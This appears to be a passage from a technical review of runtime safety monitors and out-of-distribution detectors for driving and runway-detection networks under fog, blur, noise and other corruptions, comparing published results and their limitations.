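The first term is the 90th percentile of the scores of collision frames in one part of the calibration data, with more weight on frames whose features resemble the new frame's. The second term is a correction, equal to the 772nd smallest difference between a frame's score and its local threshold among 856 other collision frames. The rank is 772 because 0.9 × 857 rounds up to 772.

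The test used trajectories from SimLingo, a driving network, in CARLA scenarios not used for calibration. A frame counted as unsafe if following its trajectory for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. There were 2,489 unsafe frames and 12,832 safe ones. The table gives the results for two underlying models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2.

| Monitor | Unsafe flagged, Qwen | Safe flagged, Qwen | Unsafe flagged, Cosmos | Safe flagged, Cosmos |
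|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Calibrated, without the classifier | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Calibrated, same threshold in every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The full method flags 89.6% and 88.4% of the unsafe frames, close to the 90% target. The paper reports that false alarms fall by 43.8 and 54.5 percentage points, but only relative to the version without the classifier, which flags almost everything. The full method raises far more false alarms than the models' own answers do. With Qwen, it catches about 2,230 unsafe frames and raises about 6,650 false alarms, so about three in four alarms are false.

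With Qwen, varying the threshold by scene raises coverage by 12 points and false alarms by 24. Some of the gain in coverage may therefore come from a more sensitive alarm. Lowering the fixed threshold in the simpler version until it also reached 90% coverage, then comparing false alarms, would settle this.

The 90% guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration and test frames would not change the statistics. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data violate this assumption, because successive video frames resemble one another and the test scenarios differ from the calibration ones. The effect is visible in the version that uses the same threshold in every scene, which was also calibrated for 90% but caught only 77.5% and 80.5% of unsafe frames. The full method came close to its target in this test, but the theory does not guarantee that it will do so in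 others.

### Fail2Drive has no weather shifts

The scenarios come from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark built for CARLA. It contains 17 kinds of shift, such as animals crossing the road, badly parked cars and a wall printed with a picture of a road. Each altered route has an ordinary counterpart with the same location and traffic. None of the shifts is fog, rain, darkness or glare. The nearest thing to weather is a snow texture that covers part of a stop sign. Marques and colleagues used only three of the 17 kinds, which involve a car that brakes hard, pedestrians walking in the lane, and the wall.

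The 89.6% and 88.4% therefore don't measure how many collisions the monitor would catch in fog. Fog changes the image features that both the classifier and the local threshold depend on. The monitor will miss more collisions if fog makes dangerous frames look safer to the classifier, and its already high false alarm rate will rise if every frame looks dangerous.

Calibrating for fog would require examples of collisions in fog, which a simulator can supply safely. Fail2Drive's paired routes would suit this because a researcher could repeat each route in clear air and in fog. The pairs would also provide the clean copies that the explanation alarm requires, and the simulator would record whether a changed trajectory ended in a crash.

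### Old failures in a new form

In light fog, the explanation alarm goes off in only 17% of scenes but catches 76.5% of the trajectories that moved by more than 5 metres, a better trade-off than most of the older detectors achieve. It is weaker in heavy fog, where a density model on CLIP features flags most images as out-of-distribution. The two monitors might complement each other, though they detect different things and the explanation alarm's result depends on having a clean copy of the scene.

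Monitors still miss failures when the text and the trajectory contain the same mistake. On Fail2Drive's routes with pedestrians in the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and its text often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. In one illustrated case, it slowed down as if following another vehicle and still hit the pedestrians. The conformal monitor also still raises false alarms on about half of all safe frames, even without added weather.

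*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness when it tested vision-language models with questions about recorded drives that included real fog, rain, sleet and snow. Alpamayo 1.5 chose the cautious action in 99.6% of the questions about what to do in poor visibility, but judged the safety of proposed trajectories correctly in only 42%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from February 2026, scored 99.8% and 72%. The high caution scores may mean that a model detected the danger, or that it recommends caution whatever the weather, in which case a monitor built on it would stop the car in harmless drizzle.

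## Runway detection for landing aircraft under image corruption

An aircraft's instruments measure its position and attitude on approach, so a monitor can check these as well as the camera image. Dario and colleagues combined a check of this kind with a detector of unusual images and a monitor of the network's internal features. On uncorrupted images, the three together caught 48% of the network's errors but also rejected 39% of its correct answers. On corrupted images, the image detector's rejections matched the network's errors poorly. It rejected 95% of images in dense fog, where the network erred on 29%, but only 19% of images with medium frosted blur, where the network erred on 39%.

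### The network and its images

The network is YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that draws a rectangle around the runway. Its images come from *LARD*, a public collection of thousands of approach images, most of them synthetic. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released it because few open collections of aerial images existed. Their software renders the view from a chosen position and calculates where the runway's corners fall in the picture, so nobody has to label it by hand. The collection also contains real landing footage, which Dario's team left out because the network had trained only on synthetic images.

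The team kept the 7,868 training images that met its flight conditions, about 64% of the total, and used 6,410 of them for training and the rest for validation. The test set has 2,212 images of 79 other runways, and each image contains one runway.

A predicted rectangle counts as correct only if the area it shares with the true rectangle is at least 70% of their combined area, whereas most work requires 50%. The whole image counts as an error if the network misses a runway or predicts even one extra rectangle. Under these rules, the network fails on 20.2% of the uncorrupted test images.

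### The flight-condition check

The system's written operating conditions require clear daylight, no fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside an "approach cone". The cone allows distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, descent paths of 2.2° to 3.8° and sideways deviations of up to 4°, and it also limits roll, pitch and yaw. Two nautical miles out, the aircraft must be about 142 to 246 metres above the runway.

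The monitor checks only the cone because the images come with a recorded position and attitude but no weather data. Corrupting an image, for example by adding fog, changes its pixels but not its recorded position and attitude, so the monitor gives the same result as before. A monitor on a real aircraft could also use the airport's weather report, and would then reject fog by rule.

### The image detector

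The second monitor reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1. Dario's team took the method from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, who computed the numbers as follows:

- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average colour saturation divided by 255.
- Entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. An image with only two grey values, each covering half the picture, has an entropy of 1/8.
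- Edge amount is the share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness.

For each property, the detector fits a beta distribution (a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1) to its values in the training images and cuts off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. It flags an image if any property falls outside the remaining range. It does not use the runway network.

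Torens and colleagues tested the four properties on a real camera fault. They flew a drone over an airfield to photograph mannequins, and on the last of twelve flights they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge amount never exceeded 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights, so edge amount alone separated all the blurred images from the sharp ones. The test covered only one taped flight and one strength of blur.

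### The feature monitor

The third monitor is a box monitor, the type that did well at finding network errors in Guérin's comparison of six monitors. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) introduced it for image classifiers in *Outside the Box*. They run the training images through the network and store, for each class, the smallest and largest value of each neuron in one layer. Each class's ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects any new input whose values fall outside the box for its predicted class.

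The paper's small example has two neurons. For one class, the first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. The monitor accepts a new input with values 0.02 and 0.35 and rejects one with 0.20 and 0.35. An accepted input can still be misclassified, because an input from another class can also produce values within these ranges.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that a single box can also enclose large regions with no training values. If the training values lie near (1, 1) and (5, 5), one box around both groups includes (1, 5), which is far from both. The usual remedy is to cluster the values first and draw a box around each cluster.

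The runway network's monitor uses the values in the last layer before the output, separately for each rectangle the network draws. Dario's team clustered these values and built the monitor's boxes only from correct detections.

The three monitors run in series. The flight-condition check and the image detector run first because they don't need the network's output. The feature monitor then checks the inputs they haven't rejected.

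### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The team scored the monitors with three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their simplest form, for n images:

safety gain = (wrong answers rejected) / n

residual hazard = (wrong answers accepted) / n

availability cost = (right answers rejected) / n

Suppose the network gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and a monitor rejects 60 of those and 90 of the 800 the network gets right. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.14 and the availability cost 0.09. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, here 0.20. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the monitor's recall, 30%, and dividing the availability cost by the network's accuracy, 0.80, gives the monitor's false-alarm rate, 11%.

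A monitor that rejected every image would have a residual hazard of 0 and the highest possible safety gain, 0.20, but at an availability cost of 0.80. A useful monitor has to reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. The last two columns of the next table, calculated from the published measures, compare these two shares.

### Results on uncorrupted images

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
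|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-condition check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image detector | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Feature monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Flight and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| Flight and feature | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| Image and feature | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

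Only the feature monitor clearly distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The other two reject right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so they do little better here than random rejection.

Without monitors, 20.2% of the network's answers are wrong. With the feature monitor alone, the system rejects 11% of the images, and 18.1% of the accepted answers are wrong. Adding the other two monitors lowers this error rate only slightly, to 17.7%, but raises the share of rejected images to 41%.

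Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors seem to catch mostly different errors, but three independent monitors that each caught about a fifth of the errors would together catch about 51% (1 − 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80), even if they flagged images at random. They also judge the availability too low for safety-critical use.

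A flight-condition check can do much better than this. On the drone flights, excluding images taken outside the permitted height, speed and camera angle raised the person detector's recall from 51% to 87% and its precision from 74% to 96%. Some of those flights were far outside the limits, at 80 metres when the maximum was 50, or with the camera tilted 45° when the maximum was 10°. The rejected runway images may lie only slightly outside the cone, where the network still works. *LARD 2.0* (2026), an enlarged version of the runway collection, adds an extended band around the cone so that evaluators can treat such images separately.

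### Results by corruption and severity

The team then applied five of Hendrycks's corruptions, each at three severities, to all 2,212 test images. The table gives the results per 1,000 images. The errors missed are the network's errors minus the errors caught. The paper reports no results for the flight-condition check on these images because the check would reject the same 205 images in every row.

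| Corruption and severity | Network errors | Image detector: errors caught | Image detector: false alarms | Feature monitor: errors caught | Feature monitor: false alarms | Both: errors caught | Both: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 41 | 150 | 40 | 66 | 71 | 202 |
| Brightness 1 | 281 | 238 | 572 | 66 | 85 | 248 | 589 |
| Brightness 2 | 451 | 446 | 537 | 128 | 90 | 447 | 539 |
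| Brightness 3 | 605 | 605 | 395 | 204 | 98 | 605 | 395 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 246 | 73 | 267 | 55 | 82 | 105 | 317 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 421 | 421 | 579 | 94 | 116 | 421 | 579 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 616 | 616 | 384 | 130 | 154 | 616 | 384 |
| Fog 1 | 242 | 89 | 311 | 50 | 76 | 115 | 351 |
| Fog 2 | 261 | 199 | 587 | 57 | 86 | 211 | 602 |
| Fog 3 | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 | 284 | 672 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 272 | 52 | 144 | 49 | 92 | 89 | 218 |
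| Frosted blur 2 | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 | 112 | 214 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 407 | 284 | 433 | 83 | 104 | 306 | 460 |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 | 114 | 319 | 679 |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 600 | 600 | 400 | 37 | 146 | 600 | 400 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 | 816 | 184 |

The image detector catches every error in six of the 15 corrupted conditions by rejecting all or nearly all of the images. Rejecting that many is sensible in strong noise, where the network gets 82% of the images wrong. But in the lightest noise, the detector rejects 998 of 1,000 images, and the network is right on 679 of those.

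Fog is the other corruption that sets off many unnecessary alarms. It harms the runway network fairly little, as it did Mahin's object detectors on real streets. Errors rise from 202 per 1,000 images to 261 in medium fog and 293 in dense fog, but the out-of-distribution detector rejects 786 images in medium fog and 947 in dense fog. The network got about 70% to 75% of those rejected images right.

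Frosted blur causes the opposite failure. At medium severity it nearly doubles the network's errors, from 202 to 386, and the detector misses 326 of them. The detector rejects 194 images per 1,000, compared with 191 without corruption, so it does not respond to the blur. This is probably because the blur mostly shuffles neighbouring pixels, which leaves the average brightness, the average saturation and the mix of grey values almost unchanged, and may create about as many small edges as it destroys. The runway's outline becomes ragged, but none of the detector's four numbers measures its shape.

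Light defocus blur can also go undetected, though it does less damage. The detector misses 173 of the 246 errors at severity 1 but rejects every image at severity 2, presumably because the edge amount has fallen below its permitted range.

Even where the detector responds strongly, it can't tell which images the network gets wrong. In medium fog it rejects 76% of the wrong answers and 79% of the right ones, and the two rates differ by at most seven percentage points in every row of the table.

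Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. This is reasonable for heavy sensor noise but less so for fog, which is common at some airports. However, the system's written conditions exclude fog, so the 666 "false" alarms in dense fog are a problem only if the operator wants to use the system in fog.

### Why the feature monitor fails in noise

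The feature monitor was the best of the three on uncorrupted images, but corruption made it much less useful. Under the strongest noise, it rejected 46% of the right answers and only 6% of the wrong ones, so the answers it rejected were less likely to be wrong than the ones it accepted.

A plausible explanation is that the monitor has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. It checks the internal values behind each rectangle the network draws, and heavy noise probably leaves many images without a rectangle. If the monitor accepts those images by default, it misses the error in each one. Correct detections do have a rectangle, but noise pushes the values behind it out of the learned boxes.

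The same problem probably limits the monitor on uncorrupted images. The network's published precision and recall imply that it misses about 480 runways and draws about 260 wrong rectangles on these images. It therefore draws no rectangle on at least 220 images that contain a runway, roughly half of all the images it gets wrong.

The feature monitor still helps a little where the image detector fails. Under medium frosted blur, adding it raises the errors caught from 60 to 112 per 1,000 but also adds 80 false alarms. The two together still miss 274 errors.

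### From single images to a whole landing

Dario's team scored each image independently, but an aircraft captures a continuous sequence of images. Guerin and colleagues originally defined the three measures over everything that happens after an answer, such as whether the vehicle later crashes or completes its mission. Two of their experiments show how much this difference can matter.

A pedestrian detector and a monitor ran in 53 simulated drives in CARLA, with disturbances such as smoke, rain, sun flare and noise. Scored frame by frame, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. It prevented half of the accidents, but when the scoring was based on accidents, its availability cost was 0.80. This was because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive, so a few false alarms were enough to end most journeys.

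The second experiment used a drone that needed an emergency landing site, with images altered by fog, brightness, blur and pixel faults. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on each candidate site, but 0.108 when scored on the site the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site can be dangerous, because the drone may have no other safe site and must then open a parachute wherever it is.

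For a landing aircraft, the effect of false alarms would depend on how they are spread over time. If the monitors rejected two frames in five at scattered moments, the system could use the frames in between, but if the rejections came in one long run close to the ground, the crew might have to break off the approach. The test images are separate pictures, so they don't show which pattern would occur.

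### Checking that the internal features contain a runway

The box monitor checks whether internal values are unusual without relating them to anything a person could recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a May 2026 study from Stanford University, instead checks whether the features the network should base its answer on are present. European guidance for machine learning in aviation calls for monitoring a system's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation, and the Stanford team argues that there was no method for monitoring the last of these.

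Their network locates the four corners of the runway. It divides the image into 256 patches and computes a vector z_p of 384 numbers for each patch p. For each corner, a learned vector w gives every patch a score w · z_p, and a softmax turns the scores into weights α_p. The predicted corner is the weighted average of the patch centres c_p:

corner = Σ_p α_p c_p

This last step is too simple to do much work itself, so the information about the runway has to be in the patch vectors.

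The team then broke each patch vector down into a sum of at most eight "atoms" from a learned set of 512 directions. Some atoms respond to threshold markings or the edges of the tarmac, others to the colours or textures of one image source. To separate content from style, the team compared how often each atom was active in the four *LARD 2.0* sources used for training (a flight simulator and three satellite-image services). Content atoms are active about equally often in all four sources, while style atoms are concentrated in one or two. The team measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the four activation rates by their mean. Rates of 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% give 0.07, while 40%, 0%, 0% and 0% give 1.73. The team classed the half of the atoms with the lower values as content.

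On average, content atoms accounted for 82% of the network's reliance, a score that combines how strongly an atom affects the corner weights with how active it is. This is encouraging, but a high share of content does not guarantee accurate corners. A second network, trained from scratch, had a share of 80%, although its average error on test images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 pixels for the first.

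The runtime monitor looks at which atoms are active in the patches that determined the answer. With a_j equal to 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, it estimates the probability that the answer has proper support as

p = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j), with b ≤ 0 and every β_j ≥ 0

This has the same form as Marques's collision classifier. The constraints make rejection the default, and each active atom can only count towards acceptance. Missing evidence therefore triggers an alarm, whereas a box monitor may not raise one when it has no detection to examine.

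The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them content atoms. The abnormal images were crops of the same pictures that left out all four runway corners. The test therefore shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in view, which is easier than detecting whether the network has placed the corners correctly. The test did not include added fog, blur or noise.

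In principle, the method suits fog well. A thin haze should activate style atoms without changing the content atoms, so the monitor would raise no alarm. Fog that hid the runway would remove the content atoms and trigger the alarm. It is still unclear whether the atoms behave this way. The team warns that if all four image sources share a feature such as clear skies, the sorting will misclassify it as content. An atom that responds to clear air could then be among the 34, and harmless haze would trigger an alarm.

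The team plans to combine this monitor with a check on the network's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes such a check, which uses the runway's known shape. The predicted corners have to fit what a camera would see from some possible position, and the check measures how badly they fit. On ordinary images, this misfit closely followed its theoretical distribution. The misfit was clearly larger when the researchers introduced an error by hand, moving the far end of the runway 184 metres forward. An error that shifted all four corners consistently, for instance onto a parallel taxiway of similar shape, could still pass.

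## Detectors designed to tolerate or track the weather

Nearly all the detectors so far learn from images taken in good weather and then stay fixed. Several designs from 2026 take other approaches: one keeps updating as the weather changes, another responds only to changes that affect the network's output, a third checks how an object's parts fit together, and a fourth uses a separate threshold for each kind of weather. Only the threshold study used photographs of real weather, and it applied its thresholds to an ordinary object detector rather than an out-of-distribution detector.

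### Updating the detector as images arrive

Fog makes both familiar and unfamiliar objects look different from the clear training images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the features of the two groups stay largely separate under corruption, but the direction separating them changes. The paper's detector, DART, tracks that direction over a stream of unlabelled images.

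DART keeps two points in feature space, called prototypes. One is a running average of the images it has classed as normal, and the other a running average of those it has classed as abnormal. If an image lies at distance d_N from the normal prototype and d_A from the abnormal one, its score is

s = d_N / (d_N + d_A)

An image three times as far from the abnormal prototype as from the normal one scores 0.25. (The paper uses 1 − s, so that higher means more normal.)

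Images arrive in batches of 200. DART has no prototypes for the first batch, so it splits those images by softmax confidence. It splits every later batch by s. In both cases it places the cut with Otsu's method, which makes the scores within each of the two groups as similar as possible. It then drops outliers, averages the features of each group and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the new average:

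new prototype = 0.8 · old prototype + 0.2 · batch average

DART does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because noise and blur damage different layers.

In the main test, half the images in each batch showed ImageNet's known classes and half showed new ones, all with the same corruption at severity 5. The table averages the results over 15 corruptions and five sets of new-class images. ODIN, an older detector, changes the image slightly before measuring softmax confidence.

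| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.87 | 0.73 | 72% |
| Energy | 0.86 | 0.76 | 69% |
| ODIN | 0.82 | 0.80 | 59% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.76 | 0.38 | 96% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.81 | 0.26 | 98% |
| DART | 0.96 | 0.89 | 19% |

DART misses far fewer new objects than any other detector in the table. The two distance-based detectors do worse than guessing, even though corruption affects the new classes as much as the known ones. They compare each image with clear training images, which is misleading once every image in the stream is corrupted.

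DART had one poor result that its average doesn't show, on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs about as visually complex as ImageNet's own. DART's AUROC under corruption there was only 0.67, and it missed 69% of the new objects. On the smaller CIFAR-100 images, another adaptive detector, OODD, had a higher AUROC under corruption than DART, 0.84 against 0.78. But OODD stores a large sample of training features and needs over five gigabytes on ImageNet, while DART stores 0.04 megabytes.

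### Streams with few abnormal inputs

A road camera may go for hours without seeing an object of an unknown class. Otsu's method still divides every batch in two, so DART would have to build its abnormal prototype from normal images. On an empty road in patchy fog, the two groups might be images with thin fog and images with thick fog. DART's experiments did not include a stream with no abnormal images. AUROC is undefined on such a stream, so the useful measure would be the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

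The closest evidence comes from streams with unequal mixtures of normal and abnormal images. When 80% of the images were normal, DART's AUROC was 0.94. When 90% were normal, its AUROC fell to 0.70 and it missed 69% of the abnormal images. A batch of 200 still contained 20 abnormal images, many more than a car would normally meet.

The team's remedy was to start with five batches split evenly between normal and abnormal images, then move the prototypes by only a twentieth at each step. AUROC rose to 0.96 when 90% of the images were normal and was still 0.89 when 99% were. At the usual batch size, however, the five mixed batches contain 500 abnormal images. These don't need labels, but someone has to make sure they are included, which is hard when the abnormal objects are ones nobody foresaw.

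### Sudden changes and uneven fog

Lee and colleagues also switched the corruption partway through a stream, and DART still performed well afterward. When they switched the kind of new object instead, DART's AUROC fluctuated only modestly.

DART's update rule determines how long its prototypes continue to reflect the old weather. After three batches, a prototype's old position still has a weight of 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. Three batches are 600 images, or 20 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. With the slower updates that help when abnormal images are rare, the weight takes about 13.5 batches, or 90 seconds, to halve, so DART adapts more slowly when a car drives into fog.

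DART's prototypes can also end up reversed, so that it flags known objects and accepts new ones. Every tenth batch, DART compares the prototypes with a group of images the classifier is confident about, and swaps them if they look reversed. With CIFAR-100 as the known images and textures as the new ones, this swap abruptly improved detection in fog and snow, so DART had been working in reverse until then. At 30 frames a second, ten batches take over a minute, so a reversal could last that long before DART checks for it.

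The swap fails if fog affects known objects more than new ones. When the team corrupted the known classes at severity 5 and the new ones at severity 1 or 3, the AUROC fell below 0.004, an almost perfect reversal of the correct ranking. The classifier was probably less confident about the badly corrupted known objects, so the check did not detect the problem. The team considers such a split unlikely because objects in the same place share the same weather. That is reasonable for whole photographs but less so for separate objects on a road, because fog obscures distant objects more. A familiar car far away could easily be harder to recognise than a strange object nearby.

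### Responding only to changes that matter to the network

DART adapts to the weather whether or not it harms the network. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, instead propose a score that should stay low for changes the network can ignore. It combines the network with a model of the training data:

L(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here f(x) is the network's probability for its chosen class, and its gradient ∇f(x) gives the pixel changes that would raise that probability fastest. The density of the training images is p, and ∇log p(x), which a diffusion model estimates, gives the pixel changes that would make the image more typical of them. The product of the two gradients is large when moving the image back towards the training data would also change the network's answer, and zero when it would not. The term Δf(x) measures the curvature of f and makes the score average zero on the training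 data. Because the diffusion model is imperfect, TASTE also subtracts the average score on held-out training images.

In the paper's two-dimensional example, the training inputs (x₁, x₂) follow a standard normal distribution, and the task is to compute f = x₂ − x₁. Since f has zero curvature and ∇log p is −x, the score is x₁ − x₂. Moving all the inputs 10 units along the diagonal (1, 1) leaves the correct answer unchanged, and the average score stays at 0. Moving them the same distance along (1, −1) changes the answer as much as possible, and the average score becomes 10√2 ≈ 14.1. A density model assigns equally low likelihood to the inputs after either shift.

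As this calculation predicts, the team's small trained network made its largest errors where the score was largest. Similarly, in a test on handwritten digits, shifting the digits horizontally or vertically hardly affected the classifier's accuracy or the score, while rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the score.

### TASTE on artificial weather

On CIFAR-10-C, TASTE does about as well as much simpler scores. Its average AUROC over 19 corruptions is 0.619, compared with 0.626 for energy. The results for weather and brightness are also close:

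| Corruption | Softmax confidence | Energy | ODIN | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Frost | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Snow | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Brightness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

These figures do not show how well TASTE separates harmful corruption from harmless corruption, because the test counts every corrupted image as abnormal.

Even a perfect detector of errors would score badly under this rule. Suppose it gives 1 to every image the network gets wrong and 0 to every other image. If the network's error rate is e₀ on clean images and e₁ on corrupted ones, the detector's AUROC is

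½ + (e₁ − e₀)/2

With the error rates of Guérin's ResNet-34, this gives 0.57 for the mildest brightening and 0.78 for the strongest.

One of the paper's comparisons supports this. A variant that uses only the length of ∇log p(x), with no information from the classifier, scored 0.636 on CIFAR-10-C, slightly better than TASTE. On images of new classes, it scored 0.45, against 0.76 for TASTE. Information about the classifier clearly helps detect new classes, but it doesn't help on a corruption test whose scoring doesn't depend on which images the classifier gets right. The CIFAR-10-C images have labels, so rescoring the published results by the classifier's errors would be fairly easy and much more informative.

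TASTE also needs a good diffusion model of the training data, and Kozyra and Reinert know of no simple practical test of whether a given model is good enough. On full-size ImageNet images, calculating the curvature took too long, so they left it out. The remaining score still took 122 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, or about eight images a second, compared with 6 milliseconds per image for softmax confidence.

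### Checking an object's parts and their arrangement

Fog changes a car's colours and contrast but not the arrangement of its parts, so a detector that judges how parts fit together might be less sensitive to weather. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector, CoOD, built on CLIP.

A language model first lists the visible parts of each known class, such as the body and handle of a basket. CLIP finds the region of the picture that best fits each part, and CoOD blurs the rest. One score then measures how well each region matches the name of its part. The other compares the arrangement of the parts with reference images from the training set. It pairs similar patches i and j in the two pictures, finds the transformation M (a combination of shifting, stretching, rotating and slanting) that best lines up their positions eᵢ and eⱼ,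 and averages

exp(−‖M(eᵢ) − eⱼ‖²) · (similarity of the features of i and j)

over the pairs. A handle in the wrong place leaves a large distance after alignment and lowers this average. CoOD adds the two scores, with a weight on the second, and treats a low total as abnormal.

The arrangement score responds to how an object's parts are arranged. On generated pictures of objects with a misplaced part, such as a cup with its handle on the inside, CoOD had an AUROC of 0.94, while energy had 0.59.

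The test closest to a weather test is a version of full-spectrum evaluation. Its normal images show 314 ImageNet classes in drawings, sketches, difficult photographs and newly collected ordinary photographs, and its abnormal images show the other 686 classes. Energy reached an AUROC of 0.594 and CoOD reached 0.796. A CoOD variant that also uses the names of likely unknown objects reached 0.801 but missed 56% of the abnormal images. None of the image sets adds fog, rain, snow or darkness.

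Sketches support the idea to some extent because they keep an object's shape and discard its colour and texture. Fog, however, can hide the parts themselves. CoOD uses CLIP to find the parts before checking their arrangement, and all nine CLIP-based detectors in an earlier comparison did worst on corrupted images. Liu and colleagues also found that very small parts add little because the encoder cannot represent them well at low resolution. A distant pedestrian in fog would probably have no usable parts.

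CoOD is also slow. It processed 1.5 images a second, so a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about nine metres between checks. A faster version, which skips the search for image regions and the check of their arrangement, processed 85 images a second. Its AUROC on the restyled images was 0.68, barely above the 0.66 from a simple CLIP score.

### Naming the kind of shift

CoOD still adds its evidence into one score, so a low total could mean a strange object or a familiar one in bad weather. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single score can reliably distinguish kinds of shift. It proves that, under mild assumptions, quite different distributions of images can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. In the introductory example, the dog in clear weather and the empty street in dense fog both have a mean score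 of 3, so that score cannot distinguish them.

The DISC method instead computes many numbers for each image. It adds noise to the image at several strengths and uses a diffusion model to remove it each time. At every strength, it compares the noisy and cleaned images on several measures, including pixel values, local structure, another network's features, texture and frequency. M comparisons at N noise strengths give a list of N × M numbers. A second algorithm then uses this list to classify the kind of shift in the image.

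With ImageNet as the normal data, the abnormal images came from five sources: ImageNet-C, two sets of difficult photographs, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. DISC assigned 48% of images to the right source by clustering alone and 62% after training on labelled examples. A combination of ten older scores reached 23% and 34%, respectively. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, DISC's advantage almost disappeared, and both methods reached 71% after training on labelled examples.

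The ImageNet result treats all of ImageNet-C as one kind of shift, so it doesn't show whether DISC can distinguish fog from snow or blur. Digits and tiny CIFAR-10 pictures look very different from ordinary photographs, which may account for part of the 62%. Each test image also belongs to a single source, so the test leaves out combined shifts such as a crate on a foggy road, which is both a new object and a change in the weather. DISC needs several passes through a diffusion model for each image, so Jaziri and colleagues compare its computing requirements to those of an ensemble.

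### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

The simplest fix is to adjust the threshold without changing the score. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tried this in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* with YOLOv8x, an ordinary object detector. They used 256 real photographs of fog, 187 of rain, 243 of sand and 203 of snow from the DAWN collection.

YOLOv8x gives each box a confidence value and discards boxes below a threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers more real objects but also lets through more boxes with nothing in them. The team wanted the network to miss at most 20% of objects on average. For each kind of weather, they took n calibration images, measured the average share of objects missed, R(τ), at each threshold τ, and chose the highest τ for which

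n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20

The second term allows for one unseen image on which the network misses everything. With half of the fog images, n is 128, so R(τ) may be at most 19.4%. As with Marques's conformal monitor, the guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

| Test | Objects missed, shared threshold | Objects missed, separate thresholds | False detections per image, separate thresholds |
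|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | 25.1% | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | 28–36% | within the 20% limit | 43–117 |

The separate-threshold figures for DAWN are ranges over all four kinds of weather, while the shared threshold for BDD100K came from clear days. Separate thresholds solve the problem of missed objects in both tests, but at night they produce 43 or more non-existent objects in every frame, too many for a car that brakes for each one to move. No threshold can recover objects the network fails to find, and between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at the lowest confidence allowed.

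The car also has to identify the type of weather it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate this from the camera, but their estimators could not isolate fog. The flows on foundation-model features described earlier flag most real fog, but they also flag snow and darkness, without distinguishing among the three. A method like DISC could label the weather if it learned to separate one type from another.

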